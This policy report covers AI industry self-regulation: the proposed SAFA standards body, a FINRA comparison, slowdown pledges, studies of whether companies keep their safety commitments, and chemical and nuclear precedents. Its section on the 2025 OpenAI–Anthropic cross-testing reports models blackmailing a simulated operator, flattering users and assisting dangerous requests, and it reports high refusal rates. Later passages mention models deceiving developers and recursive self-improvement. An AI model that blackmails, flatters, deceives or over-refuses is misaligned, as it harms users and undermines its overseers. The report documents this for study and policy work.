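Amodei published his plan on 10 June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described it as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Two days later the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Officials therefore already had a crude version of the power he was proposing, but they had no published standard for using it. A law creating an agency could provide that standard.

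David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation is one, but its regulators know much better what to measure than AI regulators would. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that AI benchmarks soon become too easy, that test results carry uncertainty nobody reports, and that a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the model. They would rather certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring than one version of a model. Their advice applies to all three plans.

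Hassabis's plan, published on 14 July, got furthest in Washington. Companies would submit models to a standards body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. The Straits Times reported that Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need excellent researchers and a great deal of computing power. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

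Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He still chairs Google DeepMind and intends to spend more time on policy. His proposed body would examine the work he used to run.

### How FINRA regulates brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds and runs to set and enforce rules for its own members. Congress created the legal basis for such bodies in the securities trade in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007.

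Membership is compulsory for nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public. A broker that left because it disliked the rules would have to close most of its business, whereas a company can leave the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and keep operating.

FINRA's staff examine each firm at least once every four years, and risky firms more often. They can demand records and testimony, and a firm that refuses can lose its membership. Firms must also report some of their own violations within 30 days of discovering them. If FINRA finds a breach, it can fine the firm, suspend or expel it, or bar individual employees from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million for failings that included giving customers misleading information and not preventing outages, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more.

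The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA by reviewing its rules, inspecting its work and hearing appeals against its penalties. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot lawfully exercise that much government power alone. An AI authority with compulsory powers would presumably face the same challenge if no agency supervised it.

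Industry funding creates a conflict of interest. Nguyen and colleagues compare it with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA addresses the conflict with a board on which public governors outnumber those from industry. Nguyen and colleagues report that there is still a concern that public governors can also develop conflicts of interest and gradually lose sight of the public's priorities.

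Inspections also miss things. In 2009, a review commissioned by FINRA's board found that FINRA staff had missed several chances to investigate Allen Stanford's fraud, despite outside warnings. The fraud cost investors billions of dollars. An AI authority would have a much harder job than FINRA, whose examiners can compare a broker's trades with written rules and bank records.

### What the three companies are planning

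The White House didn't complete its version, a draft executive order that failed to win enough support inside the administration, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the order, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

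The result is the plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). A working group is discussing these tasks for it:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out what a company must do to fulfil the safety promises it has already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

The third task could matter a good deal. Companies have promised to keep risks below an "intolerable" level or to use "appropriate" safeguards, and it is hard to show that they have broken such vague promises. A shared definition would at least give outsiders a standard to check them against.

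The group hasn't decided whether SAFA should run its own tests. Some members want it to because they think CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has too few resources. It is also unclear which companies could join. 李 reports that the first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set the criteria for which models count as frontier models, so its founders would help decide which of their competitors must be assessed.

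#### Who might lead it

Candidates under discussion for chief executive or chair include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. According to 李's summary, the companies had not yet formally approached some of the candidates, and others may have dropped out of consideration.

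The two candidates for scientific adviser know the field very well, but both have ties that SAFA would need rules to manage. Beth Barnes founded METR, which evaluates models for several developers and could want certification as an auditor. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he could be advising on standards for a company in which the foundation has an interest.

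#### Where it stood in December 2026

In September the companies hoped to start SAFA by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information. By 4 December they had not announced a launch or a chief executive. A claim that SAFA began work in October appeared only on a news aggregator. SAFA should therefore be treated as a plan, and its design could still change.

#### What it would lack

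The comparison below uses the plan as people familiar with it described it in September.

| | FINRA | SAFA | FMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Undecided | Voluntary, with conditions |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | None at the start | None |
| Main output | Binding rules | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Guidance and private warnings |
| Inspections | Regular, with a right to records | Probably by auditors it certifies | None in its published rules |
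| Penalties | Fines, suspensions, expulsions and bans | None announced | None in its published rules |

SAFA would borrow FINRA's industry funding and common standards without the compulsory membership and federal supervision that give FINRA its power. If Google released a model that had failed a SAFA test, SAFA might publish the failure or withdraw a certificate, but Google could leave SAFA and sell the model the same day. Members could sign contracts that let SAFA fine them. However, without a government regulator supervising them, competitors who punish each other for releasing products risk an antitrust suit.

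Outside testers' access to models is another weak point. They usually work under a confidentiality agreement and get models one release at a time, at the company's discretion. Nguyen and colleagues suggest tying several years of funding to several years of access, including to models that companies use only internally, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. They would also have industry money pay for shared testing tools but not for writing the standards.

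Even a weak SAFA could do things the FMF doesn't. Its certificates could stop the companies that signed the White House Accord from choosing undemanding auditors. However, those companies should hire their auditors by 31 December, possibly before SAFA exists. One person who had worked with the FMF was sceptical of the idea and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation mainly to respond to public worry.

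### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Each company turned off some of the external filters around its own models for the tests. Both published their results on 27 August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

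Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in simulated situations that tempted the models to misbehave. It found that o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as making drugs or planning attacks. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or go along with their delusions. All models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator when the scenario gave them a strong incentive and a clear opportunity.

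When OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models followed developers' instructions well when users tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more of them wrong. Neither pattern is simply safer, because a false answer may harm a doctor and a refusal may give a customer nothing useful.

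Both companies published unflattering findings about their own products, which is the best reason to take the exercise seriously. But each company chose its own tests, so the results don't allow a fair comparison of the models. The models were also already on sale, so the findings could not delay their release.

Commercial rivalry caused friction between the companies before the exercise was published. Wired reported at the start of August 2025 that Anthropic had accused OpenAI staff of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, while keeping access open for safety tests. The binding testing agreement that the two companies were negotiating in late 2026 could prevent either from withholding access to hurt the other. It would cover only models on the market, but the dispute over pace is mostly about models that nobody outside the companies has seen.

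### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter warning that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could predict how much this would speed up progress. The signatories wanted the industry to be able to control the pace of frontier AI development, a more modest demand than an immediate pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces and supports it.

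Amodei turned the idea into three steps in his essay of 12 September, which Amodei summarised in November:

1. Companies admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting access like that of employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry work together to govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to working with embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and had begun by November. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment, ANI reported at the time, and later that month he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Hassabis said Amodei's direction was correct but the details needed work, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". In these replies, neither man promised to admit an evaluator or delay a model. Zuckerberg refused to join any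 industry-wide coordination.

The second and third steps have progressed less. Several companies have talked about standards, and the United States and China agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, but neither has limited how fast anyone may train a model. Anthropic and OpenAI joined the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November, along with eight other companies and six countries. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The US and Chinese governments did not join, nor did Google and Meta, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the call.

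Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to add more than 100 others, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. OpenAI paused some training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra after failures in its own tests and systems. Both companies still released frontier models during the autumn, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno noted.

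On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that there should be "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Unlike a speed limit, which would still let a company reach any level of capability eventually, this would set a maximum. Capability relative to people is hard to measure, and it is still undecided who would measure it.

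### How to tell whether a company has slowed down

A developer can easily announce a late start to a training run, but this is weak evidence of a slower pace because the developer can make up the time by using more chips. In a hypothetical example, a developer plans to train a model on 100,000 chips for 120 days, which takes 12 million chip-days. It announces a delay of 42 days, then uses 150,000 chips instead. If the work divides evenly among all the chips, training takes 80 days and the model is ready 122 days after the original starting date, two days later than planned.

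An outsider would therefore need to know how much computing power the run used as well as when it began. Those facts still wouldn't show whether training methods had improved. Researchers who spend the six weeks finding a more efficient way to train could produce a stronger model than they would have had in November. Anthropic says it is using its delay for alignment and security, and there's no particular reason to doubt it, but neither the public nor a rival can see what its researchers work on.

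Embedded evaluators could see much of this. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the schedule of training runs, compare it with the load on the company's data centres, and ask engineers what has changed. They could also watch how the company uses models it never releases. But this evidence can change a competitor's behaviour only if the evaluator is allowed to share it outside the company. As in the two-company game, OpenAI would need to know that Anthropic was waiting, and an evaluator who may report only to Anthropic's managers can't tell OpenAI.

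The evaluator might only need to publish a short statement confirming that no training run above an agreed size had started before a certain date, without revealing the method or the results. If several companies used the same evaluator and wording, each could compare its rivals' statements with its own.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. METR, which published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, has disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, someone stole a key that gave access to public models. That theft seems to have been minor, but a thief with an embedded evaluator's account could get much more.

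### Putting the promises into law

In November, Amodei argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, so he proposed five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and developers would have to accept embedded evaluators.

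The remaining two principles deal with speed. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. The wait is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human involvement. The government could also block training or deployment when a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards.

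Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait of its own. If a developer finishes a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves 106 days in which each model can work on its successor, compared with 30 days under the 90-day wait Amodei wants Congress to impose. The voluntary wait is therefore much closer to no wait than to Amodei's proposal, perhaps because a longer one would slow only Anthropic.

Such a law has become somewhat more likely. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders support legislation on the dangers of AI. The White House may well oppose it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

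States have moved sooner. Illinois passed an audit law, SB 315, in early 2026, and Amodei lists it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the transparency laws that Anthropic supported. A state audit law could help a private standards body enforce its standards. If SAFA certified auditors and a state accepted only those auditors, a developer could not escape SAFA's standards by resigning from it. The state would then be relying on a standard that the industry wrote, so it would have good reason to review that standard. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further, which would leave room for laws like Illinois's.

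### Suspicion of the companies, and the race with China

Companies that ask for rules on their own industry attract suspicion, and these companies have plenty to gain. They spend enormous sums on models while cheaper models catch up. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said that many of the safety concerns were "very genuinely held" but that OpenAI and Anthropic were also commercially vulnerable. Rules that burden open-weight models would help both companies keep their customers.

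Some of Amodei's proposals would cost Anthropic money. He wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they have followed every safety rule, whereas an established company seeking protection would normally ask for the reverse. The waiting period would also hurt the companies with the best models most, since they gain the most from using them in research. These details don't settle anyone's motives, but with them the rules can be judged separately from the people proposing them.

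Aidan Gomez of Cohere objects to the leading American companies writing the rules and accused them of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He had said that the need for guardrails was never in dispute, and Cohere signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic two months after his accusation. Defenders of the July proposals can answer that the rules would cover only the few models powerful enough to do catastrophic harm, so a start-up with an ordinary chatbot would not be affected. That answer holds only if the threshold is based on capability and the people who set it don't all work for companies already above it. Giving smaller developers and public-interest groups a seat on SAFA's board would address much of Gomez's complaint with little loss of safety.

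According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for making its own products safe, and that no private or public body should govern the field. This view has some merit. A company with a certificate may stop looking for dangers the certificate doesn't cover, and if a common standard contains a mistake, every company makes the same one. But individual responsibility works best when the company pays for its failures, and no developer could compensate all the victims of an epidemic that its model helped to start. Meta has also already accepted some outside checking by signing the White House Accord.

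The most influential objection in Washington is that China won't wait, which Trump has used to argue for lighter rules. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A 90-day wait could use up as much as three-quarters of that lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because American researchers could keep working with their older models during the wait and developers who copy American models would have less to copy.

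Amodei's reply is to slow China down as well. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres, and make it harder to steal or copy models. He and OpenAI back three bills on export controls, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. In early December, Congress was still negotiating whether to include them in the defence bill. The controls could allow time for a slower pace, but they make it harder to persuade China to cooperate, which Amodei's third step requires. Nvidia's Huang calls predictions of human extinction unscientific and irresponsible, and his company would lose sales through both the export controls and slower training.

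Other critics consider a slower pace far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. TRT Haber's *ABD'de 5 büyük teknoloji şirketine yapay zekanın güvenlik riskleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reported that in November, civil-society groups led by the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to make them stop developing more powerful systems. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he still thinks it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince it.

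## Whether companies keep their safety commitments

AI developers have been making public safety promises since 2023, and outsiders have checked some of them. Most checks compare a promise with what the company has published. These checks show that companies readily disclose what their models can do but say much less about how they protect the models from theft or when they would hold one back.

### The White House commitments of 2023

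In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed and settled the rest.

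The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average score of 92%. Some got full marks because they had no models that generate sound or images. The eight companies that did have them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

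Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for eleven of the 16. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no score above 66.7%, the average cannot exceed 20.8%.) A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing scores the same as one that leaves them unprotected. Secrecy about security is often sensible, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to satisfy two of the three indicators.

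The scoring also rewards public reporting more than the security of model weights. Seven of the 30 indicators concern public reports, three concern weight security, and all count equally. A company that reports thoroughly but leaves its weights unprotected would therefore gain 23 points and lose only 10.

Some promises were so vague that nearly anything counted as keeping them. Wang and colleagues gave all 16 companies credit for joining a forum to share information because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, though it was unclear whether members shared any information about risks there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for the more specific promise to share information with governments, based on their 2024 testing agreements.

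The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have raised their scores, but the FMF also admits only companies that can show a record of safety work. Most of the six earned a point for sharing information about risks because they were members, but that indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points, a small part of the gap.

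The study has no scores from before the companies made their promises, so it cannot show whether the promises changed the companies' behavior. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had strong commercial reasons to do that anyway.

### Who published a safety framework

Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, 16 at the May 2024 summit and four later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Their frameworks were due before the French summit in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 companies in March 2025, when xAI's framework was still a draft. Nvidia later became the twelfth.

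Of the remaining eight, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* names six that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Computer Weekly reported that the other two, IBM and Samsung, had signed, but the study lists them in neither group. By June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

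Publication is the easiest part of the commitment to check, and assessing a framework's content is harder. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored how fully each framework's text covered the practices in 65 criteria, giving less credit for "may" than for "will". The median score was 18%, with Anthropic the highest at 34% and Cohere the lowest at 8%.

Most companies did fairly well at describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but badly at providing the information an outsider would need to judge that decision. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

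These scores measure the text, not the company's conduct. A careful company that writes little can score badly, and a company can get credit for a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI, the non-profit that carried out the study, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

### One promise followed through

xAI's record shows what it takes to check a single commitment. Like the other Seoul signatories, it promised to publish its risk thresholds, to be open about how it applied them, and to hold back any model whose risk it could not keep below them, as the law firm Freshfields summarises.

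To keep the promise, xAI would have had to finish its framework by February 2025 and publish test results for its major models. If a model crossed a threshold, xAI would also have had to hold it back unless it had evidence that its safeguards worked.

xAI published a draft that February, with specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's tests and limits, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The final framework appeared in August without those thresholds. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" into a statement that xAI "may notify" them.

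xAI therefore missed the deadline for a finished framework, and it released Grok 4 without the results it had promised. Whether it also broke its promise about deployment is less clear. The thresholds were only in a draft, and xAI's safeguards may have reduced the risk enough. Outsiders would have needed the missing test results to find out.

The August version makes later violations harder to identify. It still includes some thresholds, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach to release decisions, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". A company can improve its compliance record by weakening its commitments, so a study of compliance should also record when those commitments change.

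### Model reports and access for governments

There is little evidence on how often companies publish model reports late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that transparency about foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on, declined in 2025 after improving the year before. This finding measures disclosure, so it does not show how many companies had promised to publish the information they left out.

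Companies have a mixed record of giving governments access to their models. Three of the four developers that promised access around the time of the Bletchley summit were slow to provide it. Outsiders cannot check whether companies fulfil their unpublished agreements with CAISI. The case of Mythos 5.1 suggests that a failure to provide access is not always the company's choice.

A company can also keep a promise to test a model before release and still use it internally before the tests are finished. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", which is too late to address the risks of that use. To its credit, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use.

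### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has independent experts grade AI companies twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey, which five of the companies answered.

Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give the 37 indicators within them. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

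Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. OpenAI was second with 2.28. OpenAI's grade is a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text. The C is consistent with the other companies' grades in the scorecard, which are rounded down. The table below compares the Index with the two earlier studies.

| Company | White House commitments, evidence to 2024 | Text of safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, 2026 |
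|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F (0.33) |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in every column, so their lead is less likely to depend on one study's method. The order of the other companies varies between columns. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on the text of its framework but far lower in the Index, which also covers research, real harms and the treatment of whistleblowers. The percentages are not comparable across columns, so OpenAI's drop from 83% to 33% does not mean its conduct got worse.

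The Index measures more than whether companies keep their commitments. Its indicators include endorsing a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, and answering the institute's own survey. A company could decline to do both without breaking any commitment. The grades are also hard to reproduce because experts choose their own weights, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify most of what the companies report.

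Mistral, which came last, objected that the Index's framework does not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, so the objection is partly valid for indicators such as protecting a model's safeguards from later training. But it does not explain why Mistral has no safety framework, which the company promised at Seoul.

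The Future of Life Institute found in its Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. The best-known case is Anthropic's policy rewrite of February 2026, for which the company published its reasons. Few companies have firm rules for warning governments. OpenAI reported that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Google DeepMind says in its framework that it "aims" to share information with authorities if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, and Meta promises in its framework to provide summaries of some risk assessments "as appropriate".

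### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

None of these studies measures whether commitments make AI safer. Researchers have been able to get closer to that question in older industries.

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the main American chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care, which required members to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In its first decade, companies reported their own progress, with no compulsory outside inspection and no real penalty for falling short.

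King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report emissions whether or not their owners belong to the programme. Members improved more slowly than non-members. A likely explanation is that membership improved a polluter's reputation even if the polluter did little. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

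The results for accidents were better. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that taking part substantially reduced accidents at members' plants. Both findings may be right, since an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while most of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. If the same pattern holds for AI, voluntary schemes should work better against agents that damage a customer's systems than against models that help someone attack a stranger.

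### Peer inspections in the nuclear industry

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every US operator belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants inspects and rates each site. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs.

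Safety improved greatly in the following decades. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to one or fewer by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also tightened its rules after the accident. Since every operator joined INPO, members can't be compared with non-members, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on chemical plants.

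INPO also depended on the regulator. Rees (1994) describes in *Hostages of Each Other* how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO's criticism then helped force out senior executives. Inspections can still fail when both bodies are at work. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers discovered the damage in 2002.

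### What the AI arrangements have and lack

| Feature | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI arrangements in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Members of the trade association | Every US operator | Different companies in each scheme |
| Inspection | Mostly self-assessment | Regular visits to every plant | Tests of some models; audits of companies just beginning |
| Penalties | None of consequence | Pressure from peers and higher insurance costs | None in the voluntary schemes; fines under some laws |
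| Regulator behind the scheme | Enforced pollution laws, not the codes | Could close a plant | Can fine companies in the EU; no general US licensing power |
| Outcome data | Emissions reported by law | Shutdowns and safety events | No common measure |

The FMF most resembles early Responsible Care, because its members commit to good practice without inspections or penalties. The auditors and embedded evaluators that companies promised in September 2026 would bring AI somewhat closer to the nuclear model. Their value will depend on what they are allowed to examine. In its 2025 policy, for instance, Anthropic promised yearly outside reviews of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures kept the risk low.

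Some laws now penalize developers for breaking their voluntary commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own published framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for companies of this size, and it may encourage vague frameworks, because a company cannot easily violate a rule that says it "may consider" a pause. Inspectors from INPO, the US nuclear power industry's safety body, can avoid this problem because they judge the plant itself as well as the operator's paperwork.

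AI developers also have less reason than nuclear operators to help each other. In 1979, most American power companies were local monopolies, so they lost few customers by admitting a weakness to another operator. Each also knew that another accident could turn the public and the regulator against every American reactor. A serious AI accident might likewise lead to restrictions on the whole industry, but after a smaller one, customers could switch to a rival.

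The missing outcome data may be the easiest gap to close. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required members and non-members to report the same thing. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours. But both laws define such incidents narrowly, mostly as events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, might not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer. A count of all unauthorised intrusions by a company's models, including those during tests, would be more useful to researchers, especially if every developer also had to report how many hours its agents ran, so that researchers could compare intrusion rates.
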